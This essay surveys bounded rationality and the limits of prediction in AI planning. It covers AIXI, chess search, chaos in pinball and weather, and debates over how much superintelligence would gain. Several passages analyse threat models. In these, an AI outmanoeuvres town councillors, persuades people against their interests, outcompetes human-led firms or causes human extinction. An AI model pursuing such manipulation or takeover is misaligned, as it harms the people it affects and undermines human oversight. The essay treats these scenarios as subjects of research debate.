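# Bounded rationality and the limits of prediction in AI planning

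## What a resource-limited planner is

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited time, memory, computation and information. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people and firms make decisions, and computer scientists later applied it to machines. Every real planner has these limits, whether it is a person, a company or an AI system.

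Planning means choosing actions by their predicted results. Suppose a traveller has to catch a nine o'clock train. The drive to the station takes 35 minutes on a clear road and 55 when the bridge is jammed, which happens one morning in five. These beliefs are her world model, the term for whatever an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. A world model can also be implicit. If she leaves at eight every day out of habit, without thinking about the bridge, the habit still has a prediction about traffic built in.

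Her policy is the rule that maps what she has observed to what she does next, for instance "leave at eight, but phone for a later ticket if the radio reports an accident". Her utility is a number for how much she values each outcome. For example, catching the train might be worth 100 points and missing it 0, with 5 points subtracted if she has to get up twenty minutes earlier. Her planning horizon is how far ahead she plans, in this case until nine o'clock. The rest of the day matters to her too, but she does not plan it yet, and the 100 points include a rough value for it. Most practical planners also look ahead a limited distance and put a rough value on the position they expect to reach.

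### The ideal planner

The standard account of a perfect choice is the maximisation of expected utility. The planner lists the possible results x₁, x₂ and so on of each action, multiplies the utility u of each result by its probability p, and adds up:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

It then takes the action with the highest total. If the traveller leaves at 8:00, she catches the train whether or not the bridge is jammed, and scores 95. If she leaves at 8:20, she catches it four times in five, and scores 80. She should therefore leave at 8:00. Leaving at 8:20 would be better only if jams occurred on fewer than one morning in twenty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if by this formula. One condition is that a person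 who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Hertwig and Kozyreva point out in *Bounded Rationality* that the formula requires the chooser to have a mental model of every relevant future state of the world, with no gaps or overlaps. In a plan with many steps, these futures branch, because each action is followed by an observation and each observation by another choice. The value of the first action depends on how well the agent will choose at every later point. The ideal planner therefore works backward from the horizon. It finds the best last action for each possible history, averages over the observations that could have led there, finds the best action before that, and so on to the present.

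All this assumes that the planner already has the right probabilities. Marcus Hutter removed that assumption in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which combined expected-utility planning with Ray Solomonoff's theory of learning to define an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI starts by considering every world that a computer program could generate, and it gives simpler worlds more weight. A world whose shortest program is L bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^(−L), so ten extra bits make a world about a thousand times less credible at the outset. AIXI then repeats three steps.

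1. It strikes out or marks down the worlds that fit badly with what it has observed so far.
2. It works through all sequences of actions and observations up to its horizon, using the weighted mixture of the remaining worlds as its world model.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, observes the result, and begins again.

The agent needs no separate rule for curiosity, because an action that would reveal which world it is in raises the rewards it can expect later, and so useful experiments already score higher in its calculation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a cut-down approximation of this agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

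AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that other agents can beat it in particular worlds, but none achieves a higher expected reward across all computable worlds under the same weights. The choice of weights matters more than researchers had once hoped. The weights depend on how simple each world is, and simplicity is always relative to a programming language. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an unlucky choice of language can permanently prevent AIXI from behaving optimally in the world it inhabits.

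Nobody can build AIXI either, because it is incomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no algorithm can even converge on the original version's choices, however long it runs. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and there may be no finite calculation that shows this. If the choices only have to be within a small margin of the best, an algorithm can converge on them, but the user never learns whether the current answer is close yet. Hutter's remedy in 2000 was to cap the programs at l bits and t steps each, run them all, and act on the best. This takes on the order of t × 2^l steps for every action. With programs of only 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, 2^l is already around 10^301.

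### Why exact look-ahead fails

A planner that knows the rules of its world perfectly can still lack the time to examine every possible future. In chess, for example, the whole board is visible and nothing depends on chance. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead n half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) means examining about 35^n lines of play. Ten half-moves give about 2.8 × 10^15 lines, which a machine checking a billion lines a second would finish in 32 days. Twenty half-moves would take the same machine about 2.4 × 10^14 years, more than 17,000 times the age of the universe.

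Faster hardware barely helps, because the work grows exponentially with search depth. Doubling the speed adds about a fifth of a half-move (log 2 / log 35). A machine a billion times faster would search fewer than six half-moves deeper.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use chess to separate two notions that earlier AI research often blurred. A perfectly rational agent makes the best choice at every instant. Researchers could usually specify only a program that *eventually* returns the choice that would have been best when it started computing. Such a chess program finds the right move, they write, but "may take 10^50 times too long to do so".

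Strong chess players clearly do something else. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) writes that the player "needs only to look for a 'good' move". He tested this on two middle-game positions. He estimated that each had about 10^24 legal continuations over sixteen half-moves, or about 32 moves per position. By looking for a line that led to a clearly won position, and checking only the replies that might upset it, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each case.

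### Simon's case for settling for enough

The chess experiment was a footnote to Simon's broader criticism of how economists modelled choice. Economists of the day assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option leads to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is complex. He wanted a theory of choice based on the information and computing power that people and other organisms actually have.

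Simon's alternative rests on search and satisficing. The agent has no ready list of options, so it has to look for them. It satisfices by accepting the first option that meets its aspiration level, which is its standard for what is good enough. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but the offers arrive one at a time and he has to answer each before he sees the next. He raises his standard if good offers come easily and lowers it if they do not.

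An economist can turn this back into optimisation by setting today's acceptance price equal to what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting his price optimally from tomorrow on. Simon derived this result himself, in an appendix. But to use it, the seller needs practically complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every future day, which is more than he needed for the original problem. George Stigler later analysed the search for a used car in a similar way, with the buyer searching until another visit costs more than it is worth. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) objected that such theories require further calculations from a decision-maker who could not manage the first ones. The objection seems right, but it leaves open how a satisficer should set its standard, and Russell and Subramanian complain that Simon's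 work never produced a general prescription for designing an agent. They propose bounded optimality, which an agent has when it runs the best program that its machine can run in a given class of environments.

Satisficing is only one way to plan with limited computation. In the lecture, Simon said a planner can either look for a satisfactory solution in a fairly realistic model of the world or find the optimum in a simplified one. He thought neither approach was better in general. He had helped apply the second to factories that must set production while sales fluctuate. The full problem took too much computation to solve, so he and his colleagues assumed that every cost followed a quadratic curve. The best rule was then a simple linear formula that used only the average sales forecast and ignored the rest of the probability distribution. This rule was exactly optimal for the simplified model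 and might be decent for the real factory.

Which shortcut works depends on the task as much as on the agent. Simon's way of playing chess saves effort only because many won positions can be recognised as won. It would save nothing in a game where winning positions looked like any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example about birds. Where insects crowd the leaves and few are in flight, a bird that picks them off plants does better than one that chases them through the air, but elsewhere the reverse may be true. We can therefore tell little about how well an agent will plan from its abilities alone, without a description of the problem. Simon added that part of an agent's "environment" may lie inside its own skin, since its top speed and computing power are fixed facts that it has to plan around.

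### Four different limits

People often say that the future is too complex to predict. That can mean at least four things, and each has a different remedy.

A planner has too little computation when it has all the information it needs to work out the answer but lacks the time or memory to do so. Chess is a pure example. The remedy is a larger computer or a better algorithm. Leike and Hutter remark that with infinite computation, chess, go and backgammon all become trivial, while predicting the stock market or driving a car still looks difficult.

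A planner has *too little observation* when the facts that matter exist but it cannot see them. In poker, the rules are as plain as those of chess, but the other player's cards are face down. More computation can help a player infer more from the betting so far, but it cannot reveal the cards. Similarly, our traveller cannot see the bridge from her kitchen, and a traffic camera would help her. Even a perfectly rational agent can be in this position, as Russell and Subramanian stress, because it maximises utility according to its own beliefs and need not be omniscient.

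A planner has a *wrong model* when its picture of how the world works is mistaken. If a traveller's map is a year old and the bridge on her route closed last week, more thinking will only give her a more precise arrival time for a route she can't take. Simon found an example in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. They apparently agreed on their goals but quarrelled constantly over whether to spend on maintenance or on play supervision. The public works official saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation official saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Their ideas of what a dollar would achieve were incompatible, so at least one of them was planning with a wrong model, and neither had measurements that could have settled the dispute.

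Learning from experience can correct a model, but Leike and Hutter note that agents like AIXI typically work well only if the true world is among their initial hypotheses. AIXI addresses this by including every computable world. A real planner must use a narrower set, partly because its capacity is limited. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about, always has less capacity than that world.

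Randomness or instability in the world itself can limit prediction even when a planner has ample computation. Backgammon belongs on Leike and Hutter's list because unlimited computation would find the best move for every roll, but the best player would still lose some games to the dice. In a chaotic system, small errors about the present grow exponentially, so a planner with the correct laws and a fast computer still loses track of the future because no measurement is perfectly exact. In either case, the planner can prepare for several outcomes, or wait and see.

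More computation directly relieves only the first of these limits. It helps with the others indirectly, because a planner can use it to draw finer conclusions from the same observations and test more candidate models against them. How much this helps varies from problem to problem. Genewein and colleagues, who list limits on even a superintelligent machine, separate computational complexity from ignorance and imprecise measurement. They add a limit they call real time, which applies when nobody can simulate a living body or an economy precisely enough and the experiment has to run at the speed of the real process. They also warn that knowing these limits exist does not by itself show whether a particular feat, such as simulating a whole human brain, lies beyond them.

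### Three forms of the disputed claim

The idea that an AI could simulate and outmanoeuvre human responses has three forms, and people arguing about it don't always mean the same one. Suppose an AI system works for a company that wants a town council to approve a factory.

In the strongest form, the AI could simulate particular people in detail. It would model each councillor well enough to predict how she would react to an argument she had not yet heard, and it could simulate the whole meeting in advance.

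A second form is that the AI could predict events better than people do. It might give the application a 70 per cent chance, and over many such cases its probabilities would be more accurate than those of local journalists or professional forecasters. It would not need a detailed model of any councillor, just as an insurer can predict the number of car accidents next year without knowing which drivers will have them.

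The remaining form is responding to events as they unfold. The AI might enter the meeting with ordinary expectations, hear an objection it had not foreseen, and by the next morning have a better counter-offer than any human team could produce. This advantage comes from noticing and correcting mistakes, so the AI could have it even if its opening forecast was wrong.

Evidence for one form does not automatically carry over to another, because each needs its own test. A researcher can test a simulated councillor by asking the model and the councillor herself the same new questions. Testing forecasts requires scoring a long run of probabilities against what happened. Skill in responding can be tested only in a contest where the other side can also change its plans.

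## The view that prediction limits cap what planning can gain

Since planning depends on prediction, limits on prediction also limit what a cleverer planner can gain. Some researchers conclude that even an AI far more intelligent than people would have only a modest advantage in many important tasks. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues for this view from physics. It starts from the opposite picture, described in 1814 by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined a mind that knew every force and the position of every object and could therefore calculate the whole future. In such a world, more intelligence would always bring more foresight.

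Heninger and Johnson reply that some tasks have a low ceiling, meaning that no intelligence could do them well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the same research project, compares three games. Almost every child learns to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so there is nothing left to improve. The best humans left plenty of room for improvement at chess, and computers have outplayed them since 1997. In pinball, neither a person nor a machine can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times on its way back.

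This comparison is aimed at stories such as one in which an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener speak a little differently to the next person he meets, starting a chain of events that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. Such a plan requires the AI to predict every link in the chain, and sooner or later one link will involve a chaotic process. AI Impacts concedes that few people's worries about AI depend on this kind of story.

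### Pinball

Jeffrey Heninger analysed the pinball case for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He simplified the game to a flat, frictionless table with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between neighbouring disks is 5 cm. The ball moves at constant speed and leaves each disk at the angle at which it arrived. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

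Now compare two launches on parallel paths, separated sideways by a tiny distance db.

1. A ball whose path misses the centre of the disk by a distance b hits the disk at an angle θ from the centre line, where b = R sin θ. Shifting the path by db therefore shifts the point of impact by a small angle dθ, with db = R cos θ dθ.
2. Reflection doubles this difference, so the two balls leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other.
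3. They travel at least a distance L to the next disk. By then they are at least 2L dθ apart.
4. Replacing dθ with db/(R cos θ) gives a new separation of at least 2L db/(R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5. An error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in twelve bounces. It is then 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

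Aiming the ball to within less than an atom's width would not make its path predictable for many more bounces, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing its position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. No intelligence can therefore predict the path beyond twelve bounces, however good its simulation.

The limit on prediction is still well above what a person could reach. A player who aimed to within a tenth of a millimetre would be unable to predict the ball's path after three or four bounces. Making his aim a thousand times more precise would gain him only about 4.3 more bounces (log 1000 / log 5). A second thousandfold improvement would gain another 4.3 and bring him to the atomic limit. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precisely made parts might predict eight bounces where people could not.

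Such exponential growth makes the game a chaotic system, and the Lyapunov time measures how fast the errors grow. It is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e). In Heninger's game it is about 0.62 of the time between bounces. If τ is the Lyapunov time, δ the error at the start and Δ the largest error the planner can accept, prediction works for a time of roughly

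T = τ ln(Δ/δ)

The planner gets one more Lyapunov time of warning for each 2.7-fold improvement in measurement. Computing power does not appear in the formula. It can help reduce δ, for instance by extracting more information from the same measurements, but the warning time grows only with the logarithm of the improvement.

Whether chaos matters to a plan depends on how the Lyapunov time compares with the planning horizon. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time at typically less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons, and probably more than 100,000 years for the churning of the Earth's mantle. Chaos in the mantle would therefore not hinder someone planning a bridge, because the planning horizon is much shorter.

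Good pinball players also show that unpredictable motion need not ruin a plan. They catch the ball on a flipper, which removes the accumulated error, and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it. Heninger describes this as avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. This simple form of feedback control lets players score higher than their limited ability to predict the bounces would otherwise allow.

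### Weather

In pinball, a better measurement always lets us predict a little further ahead, until we reach the scale of atoms. Weather may have a stricter limit. In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that in a fluid with swirls of many sizes, prediction fails beyond a fixed time, however small the initial error.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose such a model can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets it represent smaller swirls, but errors in smaller swirls grow faster. If they double twice as fast, the finer model gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and so on:

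7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small grid boxes would not extend a weather forecast past two weeks. The argument is based on physical reasoning. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way.

The two-week figure is also less certain than its fame suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Jule Charney and colleagues, who in 1966 found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model and extrapolated from that rate. A historical review, *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, argues that the 1960s work did not rule out longer forecasts. Later studies have mostly moved the limit by days. For example, *Confronting the unpredictable*, from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, reports an estimate that ten-day forecasts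 could be extended by at most about five days.

Forecasters work with the limit by running ensembles, typically of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The weather is predictable when the forecasts stay close together and unpredictable when they scatter. The share of runs with rain gives the chance of rain. Palmer describes how relief agencies, which in the past usually waited for the disaster, now send food and medicine before a storm if its probability in the ensemble passes a threshold they set in advance. Knowing how uncertain the forecast is helps the agencies plan better.

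AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they have improved forecasts inside the two-week window. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in 2025. According to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, their errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of its physics-based model for most variables, out to 15 days. For rain, this gives up to a day's extra notice. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) also reports up to an extra day's warning of cyclones.

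Beyond two weeks, even gains that are large in relative terms are tiny in absolute terms. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than the historical average and 1 means perfect. In weeks three and four, the European Centre's AI system averaged 0.03. A program that corrected forecasts by learning from past errors doubled that score. An entry built with the same method then won a real-time contest in autumn 2025 for every variable, ahead of 34 teams and six national and international forecasting centres. It scored 0.06 to 0.07 for rainfall, while all six centres did worse than the historical average. Without such corrections, AI models have less of an advantage at this range. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) found that in weeks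 three and four they were about as good as a single run of a physics-based ensemble, but worse than the average of the whole ensemble.

Some research challenges the limit itself. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and searched for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for each day of 2020. Their changes to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. These cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

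Nobody can yet make such a forecast in advance, because the search relies on observations of the weather being forecast. It is also unclear whether the new starting conditions were closer to the truth or cancelled out GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim put the new starting conditions into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21 per cent at most.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting conditions, and the forecasts improved by about as much. In a further test, they kept a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both models. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent, which suggests that some of these changes corrected real errors in the starting conditions.

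A further difficulty is that AI models seem to lack the process on which Lorenz's argument depends, the rapid early growth of small errors. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) started four of them from the weather on one day in June 2021 and found that they reproduced this growth poorly. Without it, a model could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. If they are right, the true limit is a month or more, though real-time forecasts have not come near that.

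### Diminishing returns to long plans

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman extended the argument from physics to business and politics in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will one day far outperform people in many fields, but argue that the extra ability helps most with forecasts a moderate distance ahead, where the question is hard but the answer can still be worked out. As a forecast reaches further ahead, its error grows until it levels off at the error of some simple rule of thumb. At that distance, a brilliant forecaster does no better than an ordinary one.

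They therefore separate short-term from long-term goals. They count designing a bridge or writing software as short-term goals, because others can judge the finished product on its merits. Making a company more valuable over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They expect AI to be superb at engineering but much less remarkable at running a company.

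Barak and Edelman say an AI with long-term goals would have to compete with humans who have short-term AI systems of their own, not the unaided humans that people who fear losing control of AI often imagine. They picture two firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Both firms would have superhuman engineering, so the all-AI firm would win easily only if superhuman strategy were worth a great deal, and they think the world is too unpredictable for that.

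Their evidence is a set of average scores that Swedish men in different occupations had earned on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Test score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
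| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |

An average man scores 5, and two points are one standard deviation. Doctors are 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of the largest firms are only 0.85 above, although they earn three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

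The scores are not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. The Swedish scale stops at 9, so no occupation could average three standard deviations above the mean. The table also shows who gets each job, not how much intelligence helps someone do it. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful quality, such as charisma, would produce the same pattern. Suppose firms chose the top one in a thousand people on the sum of ten unrelated qualities, with intelligence counting as much as each of the others. Their chief executives would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though greater intelligence made each of them better at the job.

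The chief executives' own scores also count against the view, because they rise with the size of the firm, and a large firm presumably requires its head to plan further ahead and for more people. One commenter on the essay also questioned the sorting of occupations, arguing that scientists pursue research programmes that take decades, while many companies care mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

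Some of the essay's premises about AI are out of date. In 2022, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Barak and Edelman expected powerful AI to come mainly from short-term training such as predicting the next word, and warned that rewards become exponentially harder to learn from as the number of steps before the reward grows. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, reinforcement learning has become a standard part of training leading language models. Developers reward these models for solving mathematical and programming problems that take many steps, and use them as agents that carry out whole projects. Distant rewards have proved much less of a barrier than the essay suggested, at least where a computer can check the result.

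The central claim still holds, because a program that passes its tests is a short-term product by the essay's definition. An AI that works on software for a week has not shown that it can choose a good ten-year strategy. It is less clear that humans would remain useful partners in the contest. According to a footnote in the essay, teams of humans and chess engines once beat engines playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after the AI system AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans no longer added anything. Barak and Edelman would answer that business is much less predictable than chess. This explains why an AI's advantage might be small, but it does not show that a human chief executive would add anything.

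AI Impacts shares the essay's interest in chaos but doubts its conclusion. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them can take great skill, so the best long-range planner may need as much intelligence as the best short-range one. Chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. The argument is therefore evidence that an AI's advantage would be smaller than one might expect, but it doesn't show that the advantage would be close to zero.

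### A testable prediction about elections and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that chess gives people the wrong intuition about AI. Computers beat people at chess mainly because it rewards fast calculation, they say, and few real tasks do. In many other tasks, they think people are already close to the limit of accuracy, because most of the remaining error is irreducible, which means that no forecaster could remove it with the information available.

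They name two such areas. In forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

A little arithmetic shows what it means to be near the limit. Suppose the available evidence supports a 70 per cent chance that the government will win an election. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If p is the probability the evidence supports and q is the one the forecaster states, the average score is

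(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, a person who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70 per cent and average 0.21, which is the irreducible error. Even a much more intelligent forecaster would therefore score only slightly better than this person.

The limit depends on the information available to the forecaster, though. Suppose an AI reads thousands of local news reports that no human team has time for, and uses them to split the 70 per cent cases into two equal groups, one with a probability of 95 per cent and the other 45 per cent. The irreducible error falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. Humans could therefore be predicting as well as possible from what they have read, but much less well than all the publicly available information would allow.

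Researchers cannot observe p directly, so they cannot measure how close people are to the limit and have to look for a forecaster who does better. If AI clearly and repeatedly beat strong human teams on the same questions at the same time, that would refute the prediction. A draw would support it only weakly, since a later AI might do better. If the human team may copy the AI's forecasts, it can always match the AI, which makes the claim true almost by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by specifying *simple* tools. They admit they have not settled how much to allow for small human failings, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

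A fair test of AI persuasion must require people to give up something that matters to them. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier experiments in which people only had to say whether they believed a claim or donate a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity anyway, so success in such a test is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into a seriously harmful act.

### Systems with no shortcut

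The arguments so far depend on errors or missing information, but a planner can also fail to predict a system it knows perfectly, as in chess. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a magazine review of a book on AI risk, argues that markets, societies and ecosystems are computationally irreducible. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, introduced this term in the 1980s for systems whose future nobody can work out faster than by running them step by step.

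His favourite examples are cellular automata. One kind is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. Under the rule known as Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. This rule has a shortcut that lets a computer find a cell's value 1,024 steps from now by applying the same test once, to the cells 1,024 places to the left and right. It can skip more than a million steps in the same way.

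Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are

1
111
11001
1101111
110010001

The pattern soon looks random, although it is deterministic. Wolfram argued that there is no shortcut for computing it, and that finding the millionth row requires calculating all the rows before it.

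Irreducibility is a limit on computation, so a computer that runs faster than a system can still predict it. Someone who can calculate a million rows while the real system produces ten will know its future. The limit prevents prediction when the system is so large or fast that no computer can outpace it. This may well be true of an economy modelled person by person, but Reason offers no proof that economies or societies are irreducible, and few people who plan around an economy need to know what every person in it will do.

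The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld developed this last point in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single label, and looked for a simple rule that would update the labels directly. The rule had to give the same result as running the full automaton for several steps and then labelling the blocks. In later work they reported finding such rules for 240 of the 256 simplest automata, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can and so has no general shortcut for predicting it in full detail. Their search failed for the other 16, including Rule 30. An irreducible system can thus have a predictable coarse description, but it may not have one, and the description may leave out what the planner needs to know.

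AI weather models seem to owe much of their success to describing the atmosphere coarsely. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained some AI models on the complete data and others on only the slow variables, sampled less often. The models trained on complete data behaved more like the real system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The coarse models had learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up their rapidly growing errors.

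Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that steps forward one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. Some of that difference may arise because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can introduce errors at each. But AI weather models do poorly on extremes with no precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the small scales missing from coarse models may be part of the reason.

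Heninger and Johnson likewise concede that in relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics remain predictable after the details no longer are. For example, nobody can predict where a pinball will be after twenty bounces, but a patient observer could learn how often balls escape through each gap. A superintelligence might be better than people at learning such statistics and might find patterns they have missed.

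Even the statistics can be unpredictable, because in some systems they drift erratically over time and in others they depend on exactly how the system started. Heninger and Johnson think parts of the human brain may be like this, in which case a coarse model of a person would also go wrong. Nobody has proved whether a market or a parliament behaves this way, so the only way to find out how predictable they are is to make forecasts and check them against what happens.

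## The view that control can take the place of prediction

A driver can keep a car in its lane for hours without knowing when the next gust of wind will come, because she can adjust the wheel whenever she sees the car drift. This is feedback control, which means repeatedly observing the result and correcting it, instead of choosing all actions in advance. Critics of the argument from chaos think a capable AI would pursue most of its goals this way, so being unable to predict far ahead would not hinder it much.

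Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known defenders of this view. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides intelligence into prediction, which is expecting what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a result one wants. Each helps the other. For example, a physicist who wants better predictions has to plan an experiment, and change the plan halfway through if the magnets are too weak.

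This view supports one of the three forms of the disputed claim, the one about responding better than people as events unfold. It does not imply that an AI could simulate particular people in detail, and it lends little support to the claim that AI forecasts events better than people do.

### People already succeed in a chaotic world

Critics of the argument from chaos say that a plan need not depend on the unpredictable parts of the world. According to the argument, an AI could not carry out an ambitious plan because plans need predictions, and chaotic systems are everywhere and soon become unpredictable. The same reasoning would apply to people, yet people have travelled to the Moon and keep research stations running through the Antarctic winter.

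Heninger and Johnson claim only that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, which is a weaker claim than this crude argument makes. To conclude that an AI would have little advantage over people, one would also have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting. That is hard to believe, because human science is still advancing.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala notes that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy and send its signals through slow nerve cells. These constraints have nothing to do with the point at which more intelligence stops being useful, so it would be a coincidence if that point lay exactly at the human level.

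He also cites a study of more than 5,000 exceptionally gifted young people. Among those in the top 1 per cent of ability, 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter later earned a patent, compared with 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter. In a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19 per cent did. This is evidence that greater intelligence keeps helping people invent things, at least within the human range. It is weaker evidence about long-range strategy, because inventors can usually test whether a device works, and Barak and Edelman already expected AI to excel at such tasks.

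Sotala's evidence on forecasting is more relevant to the dispute. In a large forecasting contest, superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Most people's forecasts at that range are therefore well below the limit of achievable accuracy. Sotala adds in a footnote that accuracy falls towards chance three to five years ahead, so the contest does not show that anyone can forecast much further ahead.

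### Keeping away from the unpredictable parts

Heninger's pinball calculation doesn't limit how high a player can score, because good players avoid the bounces they cannot predict. In an extreme case, an agent might have to choose between two doors. The first leads to a system so chaotic that nobody can predict it a second ahead, and the second leads to everything the agent wants. The agent should always open the second door, so it never needs to predict the chaotic system.

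Real choices are less convenient, but people often find an option that depends less on a forecast. An airline that cannot forecast the price of fuel can buy next year's supply at a fixed price. A government that cannot forecast hurricanes months ahead can stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts.

An agent can also change the system so that it becomes predictable. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls at the slightest disturbance. In 1951 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained why it stays upright if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. For a weight on a light rod of length l, the condition is roughly

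a²ω² > 2gl

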